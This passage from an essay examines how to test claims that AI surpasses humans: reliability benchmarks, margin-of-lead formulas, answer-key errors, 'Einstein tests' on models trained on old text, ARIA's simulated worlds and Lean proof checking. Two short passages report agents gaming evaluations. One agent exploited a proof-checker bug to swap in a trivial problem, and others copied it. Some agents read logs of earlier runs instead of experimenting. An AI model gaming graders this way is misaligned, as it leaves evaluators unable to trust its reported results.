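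Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) selected questions in the opposite way for *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several models had got it wrong at least once, which lowers the models' scores. They also removed questions that fewer than three of four human raters could solve, and later those that turned out to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. These removals raised the human score from 80.3% on all the candidate questions to 90.8% on the remaining ones. The exam is useful for finding weak spots, but a model's error rate on it is not an estimate of its error rate on everyday requests.

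### One try or many

Kelly and colleagues designed the exam to measure reliability. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model is right c times out of 6, two formulas give its chances over four tries:

- At least one right: 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)
- All four right: C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has an 83% chance of being right on a single try. Its chance of being right at least once in four tries is 100%, since it made only one mistake, but its chance of being right all four times is only 5/15, or 33%. To pass a whole family, a model has to be right on all 16 tries, four for each question, so its chance of passing is the product of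 its chances of getting each question right all four times.

| | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Human raters | 90.8% | Not measured | Not measured |

All four models beat the human raters on a single try, even though the questions were chosen because models get them wrong. The raters had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators or copy and paste, and many of their errors were slips. On one question, three of the four raters left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

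The last column has no human figure for comparison. A rater who was right 90.8% of the time on each try would get all 16 right only 21% of the time if their errors were independent. But people's errors probably aren't independent, and someone who sees the same question four times will remember it. So the exam shows that models are less reliable than their headline scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

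Which column matters depends on the claim. For a discovery, the best of many tries is often the right measure if results are easy to check. A system that has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of proving it at least once in 500, and the failures use up only computing time. For a system meant to replace an air traffic controller, one mistake in 100 is far too many. Small error rates also add up over long jobs. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, the whole job succeeds only 67% of the time.

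An assessor who gives the machine 500 attempts should also ask what 500 people would have achieved, because the best of 500 mathematicians is much stronger than the average one.

### Uneven ability

In three of these comparisons, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations in physics, matched a paid freelancer on about a fifth of projects, and could not reliably answer about one in six families of easy questions. Researchers call this pattern "jagged" ability. A person who could do the physics would almost never miscount coffee mugs, so examiners can infer a lot about a person from a few hard questions, but the same inference is much less safe for AI systems.

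In Kelly and colleagues' data, misreadings of pictures account for 73% of wrong answers. Their human raters scored highest on questions about pictures (84%) and lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while the models scored 83% on pictures and 98% on mathematics. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories people found easy tended to be harder for models. More thinking time helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, the share of families it passed on all 16 tries rose from 55% to 97.5% for mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% for pictures.

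But people and models don't always differ like this. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested both on 160 puzzles about finding the most likely explanation for something. The same puzzles tended to be hard for both, with a correlation of 0.67. This is compatible with the finding of Kelly and colleagues, who compared different kinds of task and chose questions that had tripped up models, whereas these puzzles were all of one kind. Within a single skill, models and people may find similar problems hard, even if their strengths differ across skills.

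Different models also get different questions wrong. *HumanVQA* includes 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models were right on the same 261 of these, and nine or more models were wrong on only two. Combining different models might therefore correct most of the errors, if there were a way to tell which model's answer to trust. There were also 18 questions that every strong model got right and at least half of the participants got wrong.

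An average can hide a weakness that would disprove a claim of general superiority. Suppose a system is scored from 0 to 1 on ten abilities and gets 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on the other. The ordinary average is 0.91. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0.79, and it would fall to zero if the weak score did. For a claim like Wang's "in every field", even the geometric mean is too lenient a test, and the assessor should look at the lowest score.

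How much a gap in a system's abilities matters depends on what the system is predicted to do. Poor visual perception hardly affects a system that proves theorems, but a system expected to run a biology laboratory has to read gels and notice a leaking flask.

### What the machine's run costs

GPT-6 Astra's run on the physics problems cost $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. A physicist who costs $150,000 a year and works 230 days costs about $650 a day, so the system did a day's expert work for less than 1/250 of the price. A contest on equal budgets would make no sense, because $2.33 would buy less than two minutes of the physicist's time.

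The system with the lowest cost per problem isn't necessarily the best value. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost 75 cents per problem and about $1.39 per problem solved, against $2.37 for GPT-6 Astra, but it failed on 23 of the 50 problems. These figures exclude the cost of having an expert write a clear question and check the answer, which may well be larger.

In medicine, the cost of tests matters more than the cost of computing. Park reports Microsoft's statement that MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of what it is with existing systems. Assessors should look at accuracy and spending together, because a system can raise its score by ordering every available scan.

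### How big a lead, and in how many fields

Once the scores are in, the assessor has to decide whether the system's lead is real and whether it is broad enough. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers formulas for both. (The Russian astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use, and Chojecki ranks AI systems in a similar spirit.) He sorts tasks into families, such as writing software or planning experiments, and has a system and a group of experts do the same tasks. For each family, he calculates a standardised margin:

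m = d / (s / √n)

- d is the system's average lead over the experts.
- s is the standard deviation of that lead, which measures how much it varies from task to task.
- n is the number of tasks in the family.

The part in brackets is the standard error, which is roughly how much the average lead would vary if the assessor drew new sets of similar tasks. Chojecki suggests counting a family as passed if m is at least 2. Coverage is the share of families the system passes.

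If a system leads by an average of 4 points on a family of 25 tasks scored out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 10/√25 = 2 points. The margin is then 4/2 = 2, so the system passes that family. If it passes 18 of 20 families, its coverage is 0.9, which meets neither of Chojecki's two conditions for superintelligence. The first is coverage of at least 0.95, which would take 19 families. The second is a margin of at least 2 in every family, which doesn't fit with the first because it would make coverage 1.

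A more serious flaw is that the margin only shows whether there is a difference, so even a trivial lead will pass if there are enough tasks. With 400 tasks, the standard error shrinks to 10/20, or half a point, and a one-point lead gives a margin of 2. The system passes again, although hardly anyone would call a lead of one point in a hundred superhuman.

| Tasks | Average lead | Standard error | Margin | Plausible range for the true lead |
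|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 points | 2 | 2 | 0 to 8 |
| 400 | 1 point | 0.5 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 400 | 6 points | 0.5 | 12 | 5 to 7 |

With few tasks, the test can also fail a system that deserves to pass. If a system's true lead is 6 points in every family and each family has 25 tasks, its margin in a family will be around 3, but will fall below 2 by chance about 16% of the time. It then has only about a 15% chance of passing at least 19 of 20 families.

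A simple fix is to state in advance how large a lead counts, say 5 points, and require the whole plausible range to lie above it. Only the last row of the table comes close to passing. The assessor would still have to justify the 5-point threshold, and a good way is to compare it with the spread among experts. If the best expert beats the typical expert by 15 points, a machine that leads the typical expert by 5 is still well inside the human range.

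The choice of comparison group also matters. Chojecki allows the assessor to replace the expert group with the best existing software, so a system that passed might only be better than earlier software, not than experts.

### When the system outruns its examiners

These comparisons depend on someone knowing the right answers. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and GPT-6 Astra had been right in every one of these cases. The contributors are the study's closest equivalent to a human comparison group, and by this count they made more mistakes than GPT-6 Astra, which failed on one problem. However, they weren't sitting an exam, and might have checked their solutions more carefully if they had been.

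Correcting an answer key like this can also bias the results in the machine's favour. Examiners recheck the answers that disagree with theirs, so they find the errors that counted against the machine but miss any mistake that the machine and the specialist both made. A careful assessor would also recheck a random sample of the answers that agreed.

Errors in answer keys are common in hard tests. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 collection of expert-written questions, was meant to be one of the hardest tests AI would ever face. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically meaningless. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score at most 84%. A system that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the key. *The Shared Word* (2026),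 a test made of Dutch word puzzles, had a similar problem. Two OpenAI models each gave three answers that were first marked wrong and then recognised as valid alternatives, and the best human solver gave one.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending physics papers, notes that matching a known number does not show that the reasoning behind it is valid. In its tests, giving models tools sharply reduced their calculation errors but left conceptual errors at about the same level.

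Even with an error-free answer key, a test can't distinguish between test-takers who all get full marks. GPT-6 Astra's successor can improve on its score on the 50 physics problems by at most one. The Remote Labor Index also has a ceiling. A score of 100% would mean only that the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's on every project, and wouldn't show how much better it was.

Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They warn that human-written solutions and human judges will be of little use for testing superhuman systems, and they consider designing a finite, practical test of general ability at that level an open problem. They call for tests that can measure ability above human level with little or no human input. One approach is to generate tasks automatically, for instance by having systems compete or set each other problems. The other is to give a system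 an open-ended goal with a measurable result, such as scientific progress, though feedback on such goals is slow and noisy.

Automatic grading can also fail if a capable system finds a way around the grader. The same report describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others protested and tried to alert the organisers.

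### What people can still grade

People can grade superhuman work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone with a computer can instantly multiply two 300-digit primes and confirm the product, even if no one knows how to find the primes from the product. A program can likewise check a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is written in a suitable form. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses this idea to select 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, favouring those where the decisive step of a proposed solution is fairly easy to check. Because the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key that a system could have memorised.

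The rules of a game decide who won, so no expert has to understand the moves to judge the result. In the Elo rating system for chess, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, whether the players are weak amateurs or programs that no human can beat.

Predictions can also test a system, if the forecaster records them before learning the outcome. AlphaFold's blind test met this condition because laboratories had measured the protein shapes but not yet released them. People can judge a machine that predicts next month's earthquakes or the result of an unperformed experiment even if they couldn't have made the predictions themselves, as long as there are enough predictions to rule out luck.

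Engineering results are a little less certain. A test can show whether a battery stores the promised amount of energy or whether a program runs without crashing. But a bridge that stands for a year may still collapse in its thirtieth, and software that passes every test may have a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

Other work can't be checked this way. If a government signs a treaty on a system's advice, we never see what would have happened without the treaty. For legal strategy, moral advice and novels, we rely on people to say which of two answers they prefer. When both answers are too difficult for them to evaluate, they may prefer the more persuasive one. They can get help from other AI systems, or break a long argument into small steps and check each one, but then their verdict is only as reliable as those systems or the way the argument was divided.

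A new scientific theory falls partly into both groups. Experiments can check its predictions, but the experiments of 1905 could not distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's. An assessor can therefore test the claim that a system is "better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks" on only some of those tasks, which are also the ones where automatic feedback makes AI systems easiest to train.

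## Testing for discovery on breakthroughs already made

The Einstein test checks whether an AI system can make a discovery that people have already made, so the assessor knows the right answer. The assessor gives the system only what people knew before the discovery and sees whether it reaches the same result. The main difficulty is keeping the answer from the system, because any modern model has been trained on thousands of texts about relativity.

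### From Wolf's essay to the 1911 test

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the case for such a test in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He describes himself as a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher because he could answer questions but found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks AI benchmarks reward the same talent, since they consist of hard questions with known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, had to contradict nearly everything he had read. Wolf was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had predicted that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expected "yes-men on servers" instead. Fortune (2025) reports that he later made the same point with the game Go, which he thinks is harder to invent than to master.

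In a postscript, Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had already proposed a more detailed test based on older discoveries. In February 2026 Hassabis proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915.

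A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published the starting principle of general relativity. In a 1907 review article, he proposed that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, since a person in free fall feels no gravity. In 1911 he used this equivalence principle to calculate how far the Sun should bend starlight. A system given texts through 1911 could read both papers. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and then find the equations, which took Einstein years of work, partly with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Testing whether it could also think of the equivalence principle would require a cutoff of 1906.

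### The protocol

The test that Benrimoh and colleagues propose has seven stages.

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of scientists, historians of science and AI researchers checks them for anything that would favour a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen. The developers may not tune the system for it.
3. The committee supplies a dataset of everything available before the discovery and nothing from after it.
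4. The system trains on this dataset and can return to it during the test.
5. The committee poses questions that were open at the time. Their wording must not suggest what form the answer takes, or even that there is one.
6. A separate team answers the system's requests for experimental results, if people of the period could have done the experiment. If the experiment needs an instrument that didn't exist, the system has to invent it. The team may refuse an experiment that costs far more than the original discovery did.
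7. The run ends when the system announces a solution, insists on a wrong one or gives up. The committee also limits time and computing power.

To pass, the system must produce ideas that are formally equivalent to the historical ones or include them. Benrimoh and colleagues restrict the test to physics and mathematics, where experts can check equivalence, and exclude lucky finds such as penicillin. Systems that pass enter a second phase, in which they train on everything known today and work on open questions. These questions come first from mathematics and physics, where experts can verify a solution, and later from areas such as medicine and politics.

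The proposal's own example shows how hard it is to word a question neutrally. For special relativity, the committee would ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. That question gives away much of the answer, because time dilation follows from the theory the system is supposed to discover. Nobody had observed the effect in 1905, and experimenters first confirmed it directly in 1938.

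The pass mark is also a problem here. Lorentz had published essentially the same equations in 1904, in a theory that kept the ether. A system could copy them from its dataset, and a grader who compared only equations would pass it. The grader would have to check whether the system had dropped the ether and accepted that simultaneity depends on the observer.

### Models trained only on old text

The attempts so far are much simpler than this protocol. Michael Hla trained the language model GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and 32,489 conversations, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, his description of an intermediate version.

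The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The problems describe observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to work out why its physics fails. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla reports that one version scored 0.58 on such problems and that a later version did better. The 0.58 is hard to interpret without a score for a physics student or for the same model before reinforcement learning.

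This experiment fails to meet two of Benrimoh and colleagues' standards. Hla tuned the model for the kind of problem it would face, and the prompts revealed that the old physics was wrong. The reward can also give the model the benefit of hindsight, because its designer knows which answers turned out to be right.

Another problem is that the extra physics texts run up to 1905, so they may include Max Planck's proposal of December 1900 that hot bodies emit energy in fixed amounts, which answers one of the test's puzzles. Hla states in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model also includes some data from after 1900. That document describes a separate series of models, which he built only from filtered pre-1900 texts. A result from that series would be better evidence.

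The largest model of this kind in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text includes relativity and quantum mechanics, so talkie can't be tested on discovering either. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggest later targets, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but report no attempts.

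The closest thing to a discovery test they did report was in programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed models trained on old text a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 tries per problem. All the correct programs were one-liners or small changes to an example. The best one decoded a cipher, and the model wrote it by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding program it had been shown.

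*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) has a comparison that shows how weak these models are. It includes the paper's own model, TypewriterLM, and two ordinary models trained on modern text. ARC is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC, easy questions | ARC, hard questions |
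|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the hard questions. Some of them assume modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage, but a system at this level is still unlikely to produce a new theory of light. Results from models this small are very weak evidence of what a frontier-scale model could do.

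A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. By this rule, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Training GPT-1900 took about 4 × 10²⁰.

More computing power alone won't close the gap, because there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. A frontier-scale model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff may never exist unless developers find a way to make models learn much more from each page.

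### How later knowledge gets in

Digitized copies of old books can contain modern text. Luo and colleagues found library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits in their texts and removed what they could. Another team's model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Modern text also gets into training data through books misdated in the catalogue and modern introductions to old works.

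Levine and colleagues built a filter to discard documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The full model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Even turning scanned pages into text can add later knowledge. AI systems that read images transcribe the pages most accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. Older scanning software doesn't do this, but it garbles words. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on its raw output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on text typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

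Then the developers have to teach the model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias for this, but they also had Anthropic's Claude grade the answers and hold practice conversations with the model. After this training, the smaller version wrote in bullet-point lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed.

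To check a cutoff, researchers often measure how much descriptions of later events surprise a model:

surprise in bits per byte = −ln P / (ln 2 × B)

- P is the probability that the model assigns to the text.
- B is the length of the text in bytes, which for plain English is about the number of characters.

If a model gives a 100-character description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. Both Luo and colleagues and Levine and colleagues found that surprise rises for events after their models' cutoffs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found a similar rise in old-text models with no such cutoff. One of them had been trained on the history used in the test. Later events may simply involve less familiar names and words.

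Direct questions are better at catching leaks. If a model gives the right year for an event after its cutoff, its training data probably mentioned the event, although a wrong answer doesn't prove that the data are clean. For an Einstein test, the auditors should ask mainly about the discovery itself, because even a single footnote on curved space-time in the training data could make a test on relativity unfair, while a mention of Roosevelt would not. Larger models memorise rare passages more easily, so such a footnote is a bigger problem for them.

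Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1905 doesn't solve this, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

### Tests that need no old books

Some researchers disguise the discovery instead. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary and ask a model to solve them. This method can be used with the strongest current models, which is a big advantage. But a strong model may still recognise the discovery, just as a physicist who reads a puzzle about two travellers with lamps and clocks will think of relativity. To check for this, the assessor could add some puzzles whose details are changed so that the famous answer is wrong, and see whether the model gives it anyway.

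Testing an AI in an invented world avoids the problem of recognition, since there is no famous answer to recall. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, built five such worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the experiment. Each world has about five rules, which differ from Earth's, and three to six simulated instruments. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in training data.

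ARIA's system, Albert, divides the research among several copies of a language model. One makes the first observations, a second proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The last three steps repeat until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and scores had risen sharply over the six months before the test.

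ARIA's scoring is generous because it counts the best of three runs in each world and doesn't deduct points for false rules. If a system had an even chance of finding each of five rules in each run, it would find 2.5 on average, but its best run of three would average 3.4. A theory that listed fifty rules would get full marks if it included all five true ones.

ARIA also found a form of leakage unrelated to training data. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments themselves. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another. Any Einstein test that gives a system tools needs the same precaution, especially if the tools include web search.

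In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity. Kepler described how planets move, and Newton later explained the motion by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers trained a model on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formula was nonsense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough for predicting orbits.

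This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply the discovery of a law. It isn't evidence that AI can't discover one, because the training didn't reward the model for finding a simple formula. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that was designed to look for formulas. Given a set of mechanics experiments and no prior physics, it recovered Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and several conservation laws. People chose the experiments, though, which helped it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) objects to such rediscoveries in general because the builders know what they are looking for and may unintentionally steer the program towards it, for example by how they represent the data.

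### Can a language model make the jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models would fail Hassabis's test whatever their size. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds a general pattern in many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy grants that language models are good at deduction and induction, and that a modern one could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks they can't make the step from experience to new axioms, which Einstein drew as a jump in a letter to a friend.

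Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was almost nothing to learn from. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity acts on are equal to within about one part in a billion, as Newton's theory assumed. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which turned by about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than the theory predicted. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce. Zahavy says Einstein instead imagined what a person in an accelerating box would feel, which he argues a model that has only read about falling can't do. He recommends models that can simulate the physical world and intervene in it.

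A contradiction with another theory can also be a sign that a theory is in trouble, even without prediction errors. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, while special relativity rules out any influence faster than light. From 1905, this conflict could be seen from the theories themselves, and Henri Poincaré and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström also tried to build theories of gravity that avoided it. Zahavy accepts that an AI could spot such a contradiction, much as it spots a bug in a program. The disagreement is therefore about whether it could also pick the right new principle.

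The argument from sensation is weaker. Einstein never stood in an accelerating box in deep space, and students now learn the thought experiment from a paragraph of text. So words can convey the idea, though a system with only words might not have come up with it.

Zahavy also ran no experiment, so his verdict that language models are "structurally incapable" rests on the history of one discovery. ARIA's results, which came out four months later, don't refute him, because Albert could gather data without limit and Zahavy's claim concerns discoveries made with almost none. The results are more of a problem for Wolf's picture of models as obedient students, since the models abandoned textbook laws when experiments contradicted them. Unlike Copernicus, however, Albert was told to look for hidden rules.

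A mathematical reply to the strong form of Zahavy's claim comes from Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They start from an earlier theory of why models state falsehoods. That theory assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model that goes beyond its data would then almost never be right. But science has structure, and a chemist can tell a plausible compound from an absurd one. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of plausible guesses. For guesses on this frontier:

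expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the average probability that a guess is true given the training data, weighted by how often the model makes each guess. The model produces one falsehood per discovery at γ = 1/2, and 99 per discovery at γ = 1/100, which is closer to bold theorising.

The researchers tested a further prediction of the theory, that models discover more when more of the facts in their training data appear only once. If a collection has many one-off facts, it is probably missing many others, so a well-calibrated model should put more probability on unseen statements. The tasks were to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training data with more one-off facts led to more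 discoveries in both fields and both families of models. So language models can reach true results that were not in their data. However, these tasks had a clearly stated goal, and finding a new formula is different from proposing a new axiom.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A is a new solution or capability, such as AlphaFold. Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws. Category C is a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus or general relativity. They find AI discoveries in categories A and B but none in C.

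They think AI lacks the ability to choose, from an endless supply of new ideas, the few worth years of work. Great physicists do this by feel and rarely write down how, so AI has little text to learn it from. They add that developers train models to give answers that sound right to most people in a field, while a revolutionary idea sounds wrong at first. They don't blame a lack of creativity. One of their counterexamples is an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which combined techniques from two fields of mathematics.

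TheoPhysEval reports the same impression of AI's taste in problems, but neither paper measures it. The empty third category, Category C, is weak evidence for now. Shalyt and colleagues put the Standard Model of particle physics in Category B, so their bar for Category C is very high. If physics has about two revolutions a century, we wouldn't expect one in the few years since language models became useful for research, whoever was doing the work.

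The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle the matter either. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. Wolf predicted in 2025 that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said he wouldn't count it as a paradigm shift. He also remarked that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, which is no longer true given the work on Erdős's conjecture.

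### What a pass and a fail would show

If a system trained on texts up to 1904 produces special relativity, the assessor has to rule out leakage of later texts into the training data before anyone calls it an artificial Einstein. It can help to train the same system again on texts only up to 1880, before the Michelson–Morley experiment and Lorentz's equations. If it still produces relativity, the training data probably contains the answer.

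Hindsight in the prompt is harder to rule out, because the assessor has to choose what to ask about. Physicists in 1900 had a long list of unsolved problems and mostly didn't know which ones mattered. But Lord Kelvin gave a lecture that year on two "clouds" over physics, the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and a problem with the theory of heat. The first led to relativity and the second towards quantum theory, so a prompt based on the lecture would be fair for either. By contrast, few people in 1911 thought Mercury's orbit was a reason to replace Newton's theory, so a prompt that singles it out gives a large hint. The assessor could hide it in a list of twenty problems from the period and let the system choose.

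A single pass could also be luck or an undetected leak. Suppose a system with no real ability had a 20% chance of passing this way on any one discovery. Over ten discoveries, it would have an 89% chance of passing at least once but only about a 3% chance of passing five or more. Benrimoh and colleagues call one pass remarkable and five or ten extraordinary, which fits these figures. The 3% is too low if the discoveries share a contaminated dataset, since one leak could then affect several of them. The assessor also has to count the failures, because a system that offers a hundred theories, one of them Einstein's, leaves the assessor the hardest part of the work, which is picking out the right one.

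Testing only on famous cases where a new theory succeeded favours systems that always reject the old one. By the 1830s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity eventually explained them. A good test would include both cases, since a new theory of gravity was needed for Mercury but not for Uranus.

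Failing the test shows less than passing it, because thousands of physicists had access to the literature of 1905 and hardly any got close to special relativity. A system as good as a typical professor of the time would therefore almost certainly fail, and so would many systems that count as AGI. Benrimoh and colleagues add that a system that could make great discoveries with today's data might fail only because the historical dataset is too small for it. They aren't fully convinced by this explanation, because people become experts with far less text than any model needs.

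Shalyt and colleagues point out that an AI might find simple laws in artificial worlds and rediscover known theories, yet never produce a new theory of comparable depth. The obstacle might then be physics itself, because the remaining laws could be too complicated or the experiments needed to reveal them could be impossible to do.

Wolf's original suggestion is the most practical for frontier models, since a model that finished training in January can be tested on a discovery announced in June. Developers don't need to collect old books, and the model can be any size. The assessor has to block web access and make sure that no early draft or conference talk reached the training data. Few discoveries qualify, though. Wolf thinks paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year, but he includes discoveries such as the use of CRISPR for gene editing. Under a stricter definition that counts only two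 revolutions a century, an assessor would wait about 50 years for each test case.

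## Checking a new discovery: is it correct, new and the machine's own?

A new discovery can't be compared with a historical answer, so an assessor has to check the claim itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sets out detailed criteria for doing this, written for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Ross King led the project that built Adam, a robot that tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. His criteria fit into three questions.

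1. Is the result correct? King asks for strong evidence, independent verification and a report that states the result's limits.
2. Is it new? This takes a thorough search of earlier work, including everything the system could read.
3. Is it the machine's own? The system has to supply the decisive idea, a complete record has to show what people did, and the system has to succeed on more than one problem.

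Checking first whether a result is correct, then whether it is new, and only then whether it is the machine's own saves work, since nobody needs to settle who deserves credit for a result that is false or already known. King wants correctness shown by a test against nature or a formal proof, and does not accept another language model's approval as evidence.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. They define the objects involved, state the theorem and write the proof, often using commands that make Lean fill in routine steps. Lean expands all this into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

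People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions in it, because Lean can check that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author says. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that it is easy to write a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though the formula expresses something else.

The real Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers s with a real part above 1, this function is the sum

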